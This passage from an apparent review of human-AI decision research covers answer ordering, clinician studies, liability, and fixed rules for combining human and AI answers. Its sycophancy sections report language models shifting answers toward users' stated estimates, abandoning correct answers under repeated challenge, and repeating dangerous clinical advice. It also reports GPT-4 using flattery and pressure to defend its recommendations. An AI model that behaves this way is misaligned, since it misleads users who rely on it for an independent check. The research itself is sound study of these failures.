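The same division applies to a rule requiring people to answer before seeing the AI's answer. Suppose the rule raises a claims assessor's accuracy by 4 points in her first week, while she is still working out each answer. By her third month, she has learned to type any plausible figure to bring up the AI's answer, so her recorded first answers no longer show what she would have decided alone. If this habit takes 4 points off, the rule has no overall effect on her accuracy. Participants judged three or nine cases for Agudo and colleagues and fifteen for Spillner and colleagues, too few for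 this habit to develop.

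## Experiments on the order of estimate and advice with clinicians

The order of estimate and advice might affect clinicians differently from lay people, because clinicians have the training to check an AI's answer and a working routine that an extra step could disrupt. Many medical studies of wrong AI advice used only one order, including Dratsch's study of mammograms and Rosbach and colleagues' study of tumour cells. Three experiments have compared both orders, using dog X-rays, mammograms and written cases.

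### Veterinary radiologists

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined X-rays of 40 dogs and marked which of 33 findings (possible abnormalities) were present. An AI's output showed its confidence in each finding, with a red triangle flagging those at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded all their answers for an X-ray, then clicked a button to see the output and could revise their answers. A finding counted as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had marked it.

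| | AI-first | Estimate-first | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% | – |
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% | – |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% | 94% |
| Share of present findings missed | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Share of absent findings reported | 8% | 9% | 6% |

The accuracy figures look high only because most findings were absent. The panel marked 7% of them as present, so someone who always answered "absent" would have been right 93% of the time, more often than either group.

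The AI's influence is easier to see around the 60% threshold. A confidence of 59% is almost the same evidence as a confidence of 61%, but only the higher figure produces a red triangle. Fogliato and colleagues therefore fitted a model of this form, with separate values for each group:

$$\text{probability of reporting a finding} = a + b \times \text{AI's confidence} + c \times \text{flag}$$

Here *flag* is 1 if the AI flagged the finding and 0 if it didn't, so *c* is the jump in reporting at the threshold. The jump was 0.24 in the AI-first group and 0.11 in the estimate-first group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

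Even 0.11 probably overstates how much the flags influenced the people who answered first. They gave 10,560 answers (8 × 40 × 33) and changed only 70 after seeing the AI's output, about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with it. Of these changes, 47 added a finding that the AI had flagged, about 4% of all the flagged findings they judged. Unless the changes were concentrated just above the threshold, most of the jump must already have been in their first answers, perhaps because the findings on either side of the threshold differed in other ways.

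The estimate-first group revised so little that their final answers were almost the same as their unaided ones. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing radiologists with and without AI.

Fogliato and colleagues interpret the larger jump in the AI-first group as anchoring, but the flags may also have worked as reminders. The form started with every answer set to "no", and a radiologist with 33 findings to check could easily miss a minor one. Among flagged findings that were not critical for the animal, the AI-first group reported 76% and the estimate-first group 65%. Among critical ones, the figures were 67% and 65%. Radiologists would look for critical findings with or without a reminder, so this pattern fits the reminder explanation. However, the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the main results.

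The study also gives some evidence on whether answering first improves discrimination. The researchers reported accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. They did this for the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least, and whose right answers are therefore most reliable. Each answer is either "present" or "absent", so these figures also show how often people followed the AI.

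| | AI-first | Estimate-first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 96% | 94% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 38% | 34% |
| *d′* | 2.1 | 2.0 |

People who answered first agreed with the AI's wrong answers 4 points less often and with its right answers 2 points less often, and their *d′* was no higher. They seem to have been a little warier of the AI but no better at judging it. If the AI was right about 94% of these findings, as it was overall, the drop in agreement with wrong answers would have to be about 16 times the drop in agreement with right ones, rather than twice, for answering first to improve accuracy.

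All of these differences are small, and so was the study. Before analysing the data, Fogliato and colleagues estimated that they had about a 60% chance of detecting a difference of 1 percentage point in agreement, and they treated any p-value below 0.1 as significant. The difference in agreement was significant by that standard (p = 0.04), but the difference in accuracy was not. Judging by the published standard errors, the AI-first group could have been from about 2 points less accurate to 4 points more accurate.

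The finding that answering first took no extra time is also uncertain. Radiologists averaged 191 seconds per image when they answered first and 189 when they saw the AI's output immediately. But some radiologists worked several times as fast as others, and each group was small, so the study could have missed an increase of more than a minute per image.

The radiologists who answered first felt the AI slowed them down. They rated its effect on their speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group. They also found its advice useful for 17% of images, compared with 36%, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The low ratings make sense because these radiologists had already finished the work and changed almost nothing afterwards.

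One result favours seeing the AI's output first, though not on accuracy. When radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those in the AI-first group said they would ask a colleague for a second opinion in 11% of cases, compared with 6% in the estimate-first group. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. Radiologists who had not yet committed to an answer may have been more likely to treat a disagreement with the AI as unresolved. However, some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, so a few individuals could account for much of the gap.

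### Altered advice on mammograms

In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (*European Radiology*, 2026), Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues deliberately created the AI's mistakes, whereas Fogliato's radiologists used an AI that made its own. In 2024, six breast radiologists in Milan read 200 mammograms three times: alone, with an AI, and with the AI plus heat maps showing which parts of the image had influenced it. The readings were at least a month apart.

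According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on the BI-RADS scale of suspicion without telling the radiologists. The radiologists saw the AI's category before deciding in some cases and after an initial reading in others.

| | AI alone | AI with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first: followed the altered category | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
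| Estimate-first: gave up a correct first reading for the altered category | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The two rows count different things, so their almost equal figures are not directly comparable. The first row includes cases where a radiologist saw the AI's wrong category first but would have chosen it anyway. The second counts only cases where a radiologist gave up a correct reading after seeing the AI's, so it leaves out those who had already chosen the same wrong category.

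The estimate-first rate is therefore too low for a fair comparison. If the radiologists' first readings had been right in 150 of the 180 cases, for example, they would have abandoned a correct answer in 61 of those 150, or 41%. The AI-first rate also includes some mistakes that the AI did not cause. Answering first could have made radiologists more likely to give up a correct answer without the effect showing in these figures.

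For the comparison to be fair, the researchers must also have assigned mammograms to the two orders at random, or at least balanced them for difficulty. AuntMinnieEurope does not describe how they assigned them. The totals fit a design in which each radiologist saw 30 altered cases in each order, but the cases in one order could still have been harder. Even without either problem, a gap of 2.2 points in samples of this size could easily be due to chance.

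Pesapane and colleagues suggest that a safer procedure may include having radiologists first read the mammogram without AI and write down their reading. Their results give little reason to expect this to reduce the influence of wrong advice, since radiologists who had already read the mammogram still gave up correct readings in about a third of the altered cases. A written record would still be useful to a second reviewer, as Agudo and colleagues suggested.

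Heat maps made a much larger difference than order. They roughly halved both rates, although in the researchers' adjusted models the odds of following wrong advice fell by about 40%, a smaller drop than in the raw counts. The least experienced radiologists improved most in the AI-first cases, from 41.7% to 20.0%, but each experience level had only two radiologists.

Heat maps may not work as well in practice, for two reasons. The radiologists always used them in the third reading, when they had already seen every mammogram twice and may have become more careful. The researchers also altered the AI's category, and if they didn't change the heat map to match, a bright patch beside an unusually low category would have been a clue that the category was wrong. When an AI makes a real mistake, the heat map comes from the same faulty analysis and may make the mistake look more convincing.

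### A diagnostic chatbot

A larger trial used a chatbot that could explain its answers. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Doctors who did not know which answers came from the AI graded everything.

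The trial ran in the winter of 2024–25 and used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Doctors in the AI-first group gave the AI the case at the start. Those in the estimate-first group wrote their own answers using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites, then pasted the case and their answers into the chat. In both groups, the AI could produce a table that compared its diagnoses with the doctor's and criticised each one, and the doctor could discuss the case with it.

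| | Doctors | Graded cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate-first group, before the AI | 43 | 146 | 75% |
| Estimate-first group, after the AI | 43 | 146 | 82% |
| AI-first group | 27 | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | – | 30 | 87% |

The two orders did not differ reliably in overall score. The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher. The trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could have missed a smaller one. A large advantage for the AI-first group is still possible, but answering first is unlikely to have been more than about 2 points better in this setting.

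The 75% figure for conventional resources comes from the estimate-first group's first answers. No group revised its answers without the AI, so some of the estimate-first group's improvement to 82% may come from looking at the case again. The AI-first group also scored above 75%. That comparison avoids this problem, but it is between different doctors.

The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call the clinically actionable decisions. This is the clearest sign in any of the clinical experiments that order matters, and it favours seeing the AI's answer first. However, it was one of several secondary comparisons, and the researchers used a test that treats each case as independent. Each doctor completed about four cases, and a good diagnostician will do well on most of them, so the p-value probably understates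 the uncertainty.

The doctors who answered first were much more willing to revise than the veterinary radiologists. Their scores on the actionable decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. This is what we would expect from Yaniv's explanation for egocentric discounting, because the chatbot gave reasons for its answer and the veterinary AI gave only a percentage. The chatbot also criticised the doctors' own answers, and the procedure required them to decide explicitly whether to keep or revise each response. The doctors also had more to gain from revising, because the chatbot scored 87% and they scored 75%.

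The trial does not isolate the effect of order, because the doctors' answers influenced the AI's answers. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering what the doctor had written, but it did not reliably do so. Everett and colleagues checked 29 encounters from each group, drawn from the same two cases. In the estimate-first group, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of encounters. In the other group, where the AI had not seen a doctor's answers, its list included all three diagnoses from a matched doctor in the estimate-first group in only 3% of encounters.

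The estimate-first doctors therefore received different advice. An AI that repeats a doctor's diagnoses has less to add, and its agreement looks like independent confirmation even though it partly repeats what the doctor said. This could explain why the AI-first group did better on the actionable decisions, even if the order had no effect on the doctors. An experiment could separate the effect of the order from the effect of the advice by having doctors answer first but sending the AI only the case.

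Answering first also seems to have taken a little longer (688 seconds per case compared with 631), though this difference could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. But all six were in the estimate-first group, so excluding them weakened the protection that random assignment gives against differences between the groups.

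### Why residents revised their answers

These experiments recorded what clinicians changed but not why. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) asked ten radiology residents in Romania for their reasons. The residents rated 223 breasts on the BI-RADS scale and stated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later, they saw the same images with a commercial AI's assessment and their own earlier ratings, and could change either the category or their confidence.

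They changed the category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%) and changed only their confidence in another 325 (14.6%). For each change, they chose one of three reasons.

| Reason | Changes of category | Changes of confidence only |
|---|---|---|
| The AI highlighted a finding they had overlooked | 79 (37%) | 18 (6%) |
| They trusted the AI over their first judgment | 70 (32%) | 271 (83%) |
| Other or unclear | 67 (31%) | 36 (11%) |

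Residents attributed only about a third of their category changes to noticing something new in the image, and another third to trust in the AI. They may not know their own reasons perfectly, and someone who trusts an AI's mark may also come to see the marked spot as suspicious.

The 83% figure is harder to interpret. A resident who kept the same category had not replaced their own judgment with the AI's, but the form had no option such as "the AI agreed with me". Many residents probably chose "trust in AI" because it was the closest option available.

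The residents' changes brought their category closer to the consensus of two experienced breast radiologists in 131 cases and took it further away in 80. Exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. The improvement was larger for breasts that the experts placed in category 4 or 5, which are suspicious enough that doctors usually consider a biopsy. Residents put 72.0% of these in category 4 or 5 before seeing the AI's output and 82.3% afterwards, without raising more false alarms.

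Confidence rose much more consistently than agreement with the experts, increasing in 372 readings and decreasing in only 57. Cîrlig and colleagues had no group that reread the images without AI, so some of the increase may have come from seeing them a second time. But if an AI's agreement makes people surer of wrong answers as well as right ones, answering first has a drawback that error rates don't measure. Residents who are surer of a wrong answer are less likely to ask for help.

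Residents changed their first answer most often when they were least sure of it. They revised the category in 27.0% of readings where their confidence had been 2 out of 5, but in only 3.6% where it had been 5. This is reasonable if their confidence tracked their accuracy. But it also means that recording a first estimate protects people least from the AI's influence on the cases they find hardest.

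### Legal liability

A hospital might require radiologists to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, even if this doesn't improve their accuracy, because the order could affect how a court judges their mistakes. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, by the psychologist Michael Bernstein and colleagues (*Nature Health*, March 2026), tested whether the order matters to jurors, using 282 mock jurors.

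The jurors read about a patient who arrived at an emergency department with neurological symptoms and had a brain scan. An AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. Doctors then gave the patient a drug that worsened the bleeding, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. Half of the jurors were told that the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, and the rest that the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it. The jurors then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient.

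The share of participants who sided with the patient was 74.7% when the version they read described a single reading and 52.9% when it described two. The radiologist made the same mistake with the same consequences in both versions.

The radiologist who answered before seeing the AI's result also read the scan twice, so the study cannot separate the effect of the order from the effect of the extra work. Jurors may have been rewarding the extra care, and might have been just as lenient toward a radiologist who read the scan twice with the AI's result in view both times. In the AJMC interview *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that each practice has to weigh the longer reading time against the lower legal risk for itself.

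The legal incentive is also in tension with the patient's interest. The radiologist in the story rejected correct advice, and answering first may well make that mistake more common. The veterinary radiologists who answered first kept their answers in about 95% of their disagreements with the AI, although the AI was more accurate overall. A rule that makes clinicians less likely to accept an AI's corrections could harm more patients, even if it makes each case easier to defend.

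Hospitals can also reduce the legal risk without changing the order. Bernstein says that in his team's other experiments, people were more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with an AI if they knew how often the AI made mistakes. He suspects that jurors otherwise assume AI is more accurate than it is.

None of this shows how jurors would react to the opposite mistake, in which a radiologist sees a bleed, learns that the AI found nothing, and changes the answer to "no bleeding". A recorded first reading might then count against the radiologist, because it would prove they had seen the bleed before deferring to the AI.

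## What changes when the AI is told the person's estimate

In most of the experiments so far, the AI's answer did not depend on the person's estimate, because the researchers had scripted the answer or the software never received the estimate. A chatbot's answer can depend on it, because a language model uses everything in the conversation to produce its reply, including a message like "I think it's about 100 kilometres, is that right?" In Everett's trial, the doctor's diagnoses influenced the AI's supposedly independent list, which often repeated them.

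People should therefore keep their first estimate from the AI, as well as make it early. Suppose the woman estimating the distance between the two towns guesses 100 kilometres, and the AI would answer 140 if she didn't mention her guess. The best weight on the AI's answer is still 0.8, because its typical error is half hers (10 kilometres against 20) and their errors are independent. If she mentions her guess, the AI answers 115 instead.

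| | She keeps her guess private | She tells the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 140 | 115 |
| Gap between the two answers | 40 | 15 |
| Her final answer at a weight of 0.8 | 132 | 112 |
| Chance of a gap at least this large, given their typical errors | 7% | 50% |

She applies the same rule in both cases, but her final estimate is 20 kilometres lower when the AI is told her guess. A researcher would then record a weight on advice of 0.8. Measured against the AI's unprompted answer, the weight is only 0.3, because she has moved 12 of the 40 kilometres between her guess and that answer.

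She also misjudges how confident to be. She might look at a map if the gap were 40, which is unusual enough to suggest that one of the answers is badly off. But a gap of 15 looks like ordinary disagreement between two decent estimates, so she has no reason to check.

When an AI sometimes switches to a person's answer to a yes-or-no question, its agreement becomes weaker evidence that the person is right, but its disagreement remains as informative as before. If a man is right 60% of the time and an AI 80%, with independent errors, they are right 86% of the time when they agree. If the AI switches to his answer in half of the cases where it would have disagreed, whether or not he is right, that figure falls to 69%. When it still disagrees, he is right 27% of the time, the same as without switching. If the AI always switches, they always agree and are right 60% of the time, so he learns nothing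 from its answer.

Repeated consultation can make the problem worse. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths model a user who follows Bayes' rule and treats each reply as fresh evidence about the world. If the AI instead chooses evidence that fits the user's current hypothesis, the user grows more and more confident without getting closer to the truth, even if the user has no confirmation bias.

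### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with the user more than the evidence warrants. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, define the factual kind as a shift from the answer the model would otherwise give toward a user's mistaken and unsupported belief. *SWAY* (2026) measures sycophancy by testing whether the same model would have answered differently if the user had taken the opposite view.

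Some movement toward the user's estimate is reasonable, because that estimate is also evidence. An ideal AI that knew the woman's guess and how accurate she was would have moved from 140 kilometres to 132. The actual AI moved to 115, and the extra 17 kilometres are sycophancy.

She would misuse even the ideal AI's answer of 132 if she didn't know that it already included her guess. If she treats the answer as independent and gives it a weight of 0.8, she counts her guess twice and ends at about 126. She should either adopt the 132 outright or keep her guess private and combine it with the AI's independent answer herself.

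### How far current models move

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured this movement on a continuous scale. They wrote about 11,000 prompts on 349 claims, such as whether daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious. The prompts implied different degrees of belief in the claim but gave no new evidence for it. Other language models then estimated the probability that each prompt and each reply expressed. For each claim, the researchers fitted the line

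$$\text{log odds}_{\text{reply}} = a + b \times \text{log odds}_{\text{user}}$$

The score is the average *b* multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means the user's view doesn't affect the reply, and 100 means the reply shifts as much as the user's view does. The table shows six leading models as of August 2026.

| Model | Score when the user asks a question | Score when the user assigns a task |
|---|---|---|
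| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

Suppose a model would express a probability of 50% to a neutral user. If the user instead seems 80% sure, the model would express about 60% at a score of 28 and about 73% at a score of 70. An estimate buried in a task ("write the stock plan for 100 orders") may therefore get less correction than the same estimate in a question. The researchers counted only tasks in which the truth of the claim clearly mattered to the user or the stakes were high. The exact scores are less certain than the ranking because they depend on which language models do the judging.

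Shapira and colleagues gave four models multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer that contradicted the model's own. Half the suggestions were right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from an apparently reliable source, such as a textbook, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was less sycophantic but also made less use of good evidence.

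Prompts that warned models against deferring to the user had the same drawback, because they also made models less likely to follow reliable sources. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) similarly warns that suppressing a model's tendency to give way without evidence can weaken its tendency to correct mistakes when evidence arrives. Keeping an estimate private avoids this trade-off, since the model has no opinion to defer to and can still use any evidence the person supplies.

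### Stating an estimate or challenging an answer

A person can reveal an estimate in the question or after the AI has answered. An experiment from July 2026 suggests that revealing it afterward can move a model much further. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, published by the consultancy Charles River Associates, Cohen and Hage-Youssef of McGill University asked two small models to price a premium T-shirt that cost 12 dollars to make. Without any suggestion, the median price was 65 dollars from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58 dollars from GPT-5.4 Mini.

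The researchers then added a price attributed to someone such as an intern, a manager or a consulting firm. In some runs they included the price in the original question. In others they introduced it after the model's first answer, following the words "Are you sure", and repeated it up to four more times if the model did not adopt it. The table shows how often each model recommended exactly the suggested price.

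| Suggested price (Claude / GPT) | Claude: in the question | Claude: after one challenge | Claude: after up to five | GPT: in the question | GPT: after one challenge | GPT: after up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $52 / $47 | 23% | 99.6% | 100% | 5% | 26% | 69% |
| $78 / $70 | 15% | 98% | 100% | 7% | 32% | 68% |
| $100 / $90 | 0.1% | 64% | 99% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 11% |
| $160 / $160 | 0% | 13% | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

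When the question included a price of 78 dollars, Claude moved its estimate about 45% of the way there on average. After a single challenge, it almost always adopted the price outright. It also rewrote its reasons. In one conversation, it went from 48 to 160 dollars on an intern's word and reclassified the shirt from premium to luxury in its new explanation. Someone who read only the second answer couldn't tell that the price came from the user.

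Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that a challenge moves both models further than including the price in the question, but the evidence for GPT is mixed. Its answers were often close to the suggested price without matching it. With 70 dollars in the question, 85% of its answers were within 2 dollars of that price, compared with about 69% after up to five challenges. With 47 dollars, the figures were 49% and about 72%. The challenge also used more forceful wording than the original question, so timing was not the only difference between the two conditions. Because the shirt had no correct price, the experiment can show how far the answers moved but not whether they became less accurate.

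An earlier benchmark, SycEval (2025), had reported the opposite, that models gave way slightly more often when the user objected before the model answered. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in that comparison. In SycEval's milder objections, the user named a specific answer only when objecting in advance. Naming an answer made models follow the user 14 to 50 percentage points more often. When the user named an answer in both orders, models in three of five tests followed the user less if the objection came first. All of the tests used small open models.

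The way a user challenges a model's answer affects how often the model changes it, so a model that keeps its answer when asked "are you sure?" may still change it when told the user's estimate. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models on short moral dilemmas and subtracted the rate at which answers changed without any pressure. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer 25.5 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 4.0 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer without giving another. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the dispute had the larger effect (21.7 points, compared with 13.1 for the opinion).

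Both kinds of pressure had an effect nearly 40 points larger on dilemmas where the model's answers varied from one attempt to the next than on dilemmas it always answered the same way. Models therefore move most toward the user's view when their own answers are uncertain, which is when the user has the most reason to want an independent opinion.

### When clinicians share their reasoning

People often share their reasons along with their estimate, and good reasons should help. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, March 2026) tested this with 61 published medical cases and 21 versions of eight models. Each model diagnosed a case alone, then saw it again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and with instructions to do its own analysis. One version of the list came from an expert and included the correct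 diagnosis, while a misleading version left it out.

Expert reasoning raised the share of AI answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and every model improved. Misleading reasoning lowered that share by 5.4 points. GPT-4o, an older model, dropped 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

Sharing is less useful to doctors than these averages suggest. The gain is almost four times the loss, but it came when the expert's list already contained the right diagnosis, so a model could improve just by copying it. A doctor gains little from an AI that repeats a diagnosis already on her list. She needs the AI to supply the diagnosis when she has missed it, and sharing made that less likely. GPT-5 with its extended reasoning turned off included the correct diagnosis 75.5% of the time alone and 65.1% of the time after seeing a list without it.

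Sharing expert reasoning may help more with choosing among possible diagnoses. It made all 21 versions more likely to rank the correct diagnosis first, which could help a doctor who has the right answer on her list but doesn't know which one it is.

Models given misleading reasoning also repeated dangerous advice. Clinicians had rated some of the misleading next steps as potentially fatal. On average, the models repeated 32% of these steps in at least one of 20 runs, but only 5% in more than half of the runs. Asking the same question in several separate conversations could therefore reveal some of the advice that a model has copied.

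Lopez and colleagues tested a simpler precaution, adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning. In the three models they tested, this recovered the diagnoses lost to misleading reasoning and kept the benefit of expert reasoning. Someone who must share an estimate should therefore say how unsure they are.

### Models that keep their answer

Some models have the opposite fault. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues recorded 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who used GPT-4 to choose a clothing brand for investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that when the consultants questioned GPT-4's recommendation, the model defended it with more statistics, then apologies and flattery, and then a wider range of arguments. The researchers advise checking an AI's answers outside the chat.

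This is evidence about a model from 2023. Downes also doubts that the task had a correct answer, and without one it is hard to tell whether a defence is stubborn or justified.

Newer models differ widely in how they respond to a person's estimate. Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician argue for the right diagnosis when the model was wrong, and for a plausible but wrong diagnosis when the model was right.

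| Model | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning | 26% | 6% |

Extended reasoning made GPT-5 much less likely to accept a clinician's argument, but no better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Its *d′*, a measure of how well it distinguished the two, was about 1.2 without extended reasoning and 0.9 with it. These experiments counted how often models changed their answers, so they don't show whether newer models also become more persuasive under pressure, as GPT-4 did.

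A model that rarely changes its answer is useful as a second opinion because telling it the person's estimate influences its answer less. It is less useful for discussion, since it may reject a valid correction, and a user who keeps arguing with it may come to accept its mistake.

### Asking first and disclosing afterwards

When a person knows something the AI doesn't, sharing it is worth some loss of independence, but people can often share the fact without their estimate. The sales manager can tell the AI that a large customer cancelled this morning and leave out her forecast of 100 orders. The AI can then use the news, and its forecast is still a check on hers.

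People also have to share their reasoning if they want the AI to find faults in it. The AI does this best when it can check the answer step by step. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pressure by redoing the calculation, and reached the right answer in 85% to 94% of those replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones when the user stated an opposing opinion.

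In most cases a person can get both benefits by asking the AI first and sharing their estimate afterwards. The woman with the two towns writes down 100, asks for the distance without mentioning her estimate, and records the AI's answer of 140. She can then explain how she reached 100. If she mentions that she wants the straight-line distance and the AI changes its answer to 110, she has good reason to use the new figure, because the AI had answered a different question. If she says only that she guessed 100 and the AI lowers its answer to 115, she should keep using 140.

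The first question must also be neutral, because wording can reveal an opinion without stating it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes a model that gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 direct queries. But in conversations with people who were deciding how much to donate, its position moved toward theirs.

When a model readily follows the user, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting its independent list of diagnoses before the doctor shares hers. They simulated the conversations, so their study doesn't show whether real doctors would make better decisions this way. A doctor can still answer first under this recommendation if she writes down her own diagnosis before opening the chat and leaves it out of her first message.

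## Combining human and AI answers by a fixed rule

Once a person and an AI have each answered without seeing the other's answer, a rule chosen in advance can combine the two. The woman with the two towns could write down 100, ask the AI without mentioning her guess, and average the two answers whatever she thinks of the AI's 140. She still answers first, as in the estimate-first order, but she can no longer give too much weight to either number.

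### Averaging numbers

A simple average gives each answer a weight of 0.5, which corrects egocentric discounting when the two sources are about equally accurate. The average can even be more accurate than the better source. If the person's and the AI's errors are independent and unbiased, the expected squared error of the average is $(\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_A^2)/4$. When the AI is the more accurate source, this is lower than the AI's own as long as $\sigma_H^2 < 3\sigma_A^2$, meaning the person's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the AI's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.3. The sales manager's typical error was twice the AI's, which is above both limits.

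An accuracy-weighted average gives more weight to the source with the better record, ideally using the best weight derived earlier. This requires a record of past errors, and the gain over equal weights may be modest. *From Many Models, One* (2025) describes work by Elliott and Liao showing that the best weights, even when known exactly, can be only slightly better than equal ones.

Forecasting is a good way to test such rules because the outcomes eventually become known. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) combined an AI's forecasts with prices from prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. They fitted the weights to questions with known outcomes and scored the combined forecasts on questions left out of the fitting. The Brier score in the table is the average squared gap between the forecast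 and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

| Questions | AI alone | Market alone | Weighted average | Weight on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder set | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 |
| Easier set | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 |

On the harder set, the rule would combine an AI forecast of 40% and a market forecast of 70% into a forecast of about 60%. The combined forecasts were more accurate than either source alone, even though the AI was less accurate than the market. On the easier set, the AI alone was slightly more accurate than the combination.

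Combining sources with weights that were not fitted to them can produce a worse forecast than using the better source alone. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the average forecast of four AI models scored 0.219 and the market price scored 0.176 (lower is better). A blend with equal weights scored 0.189, and one that gave the models a weight of only 0.2 scored 0.179, still slightly worse than the market alone.

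A weaker source helps only if its disagreements with the stronger one tend to point toward the truth. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested this on 4,974 questions with four open models that could not search the web. The best model's squared error was 25% higher than that of the existing forecasts, which came from markets, crowds and statistical methods. Even so, combining the sources with weights learned from earlier questions gave an error 3.4% lower than that of the existing forecasts alone (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%). When the models saw the existing forecast before giving their own, combining the two helped only about half as much. This is another reason to keep an estimate private until the AI has answered.

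### The hybrid confirmation tree

The hybrid confirmation tree is a rule for combining yes-or-no answers, which have no useful average when they disagree. One person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without seeing either answer.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, derive how accurate this is. Let *p* be the chance that a person is right and *q* the chance that the AI is right, and suppose that all three answers are independent. The final answer is right in any of these cases:

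- The first person and the AI are both right, with probability $pq$.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the tie-breaker is right, with probability $p(1-q)p$.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the tie-breaker is right, with probability $(1-p)qp$.

The accuracy of the tree is the sum:

$$pq + p^2(1-q) + p(1-p)q$$

If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the tree is right 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 82.6% of the time, more often than a person or the AI alone. The first person and the AI agree in 62% of cases, and their shared answer is right in 90% of those. In the other 38%, the tie-breaker is right 70% of the time, while the AI would be right only 63% of the time.

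The tree in this example uses 1.38 people per case on average. A majority vote among three people, with the third voting only if the first two disagree, would use 2.42 people and be right 78.4% of the time. When Berger and colleagues simulated both methods on six existing datasets, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than the majority vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments.

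An organisation can also choose which mistakes the tree makes more often, by changing how confident the AI must be before it answers "yes". A cancer clinic could set a low threshold so that the AI flags more patients. If the AI flagged everyone, one doctor's "yes" would be enough for a positive result, and if it flagged nobody, both doctors would have to say "yes".

### Tie-breakers compared with advised people

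In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and three co-authors compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. They used ten datasets containing 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people. Doctors had diagnosed skin lesions and growths in the colon, while lay people had judged, for example, whether videos were deepfakes. For each case, the researchers worked out what the tree would have decided using the AI's answer and each possible pair of people who had judged the case without AI.

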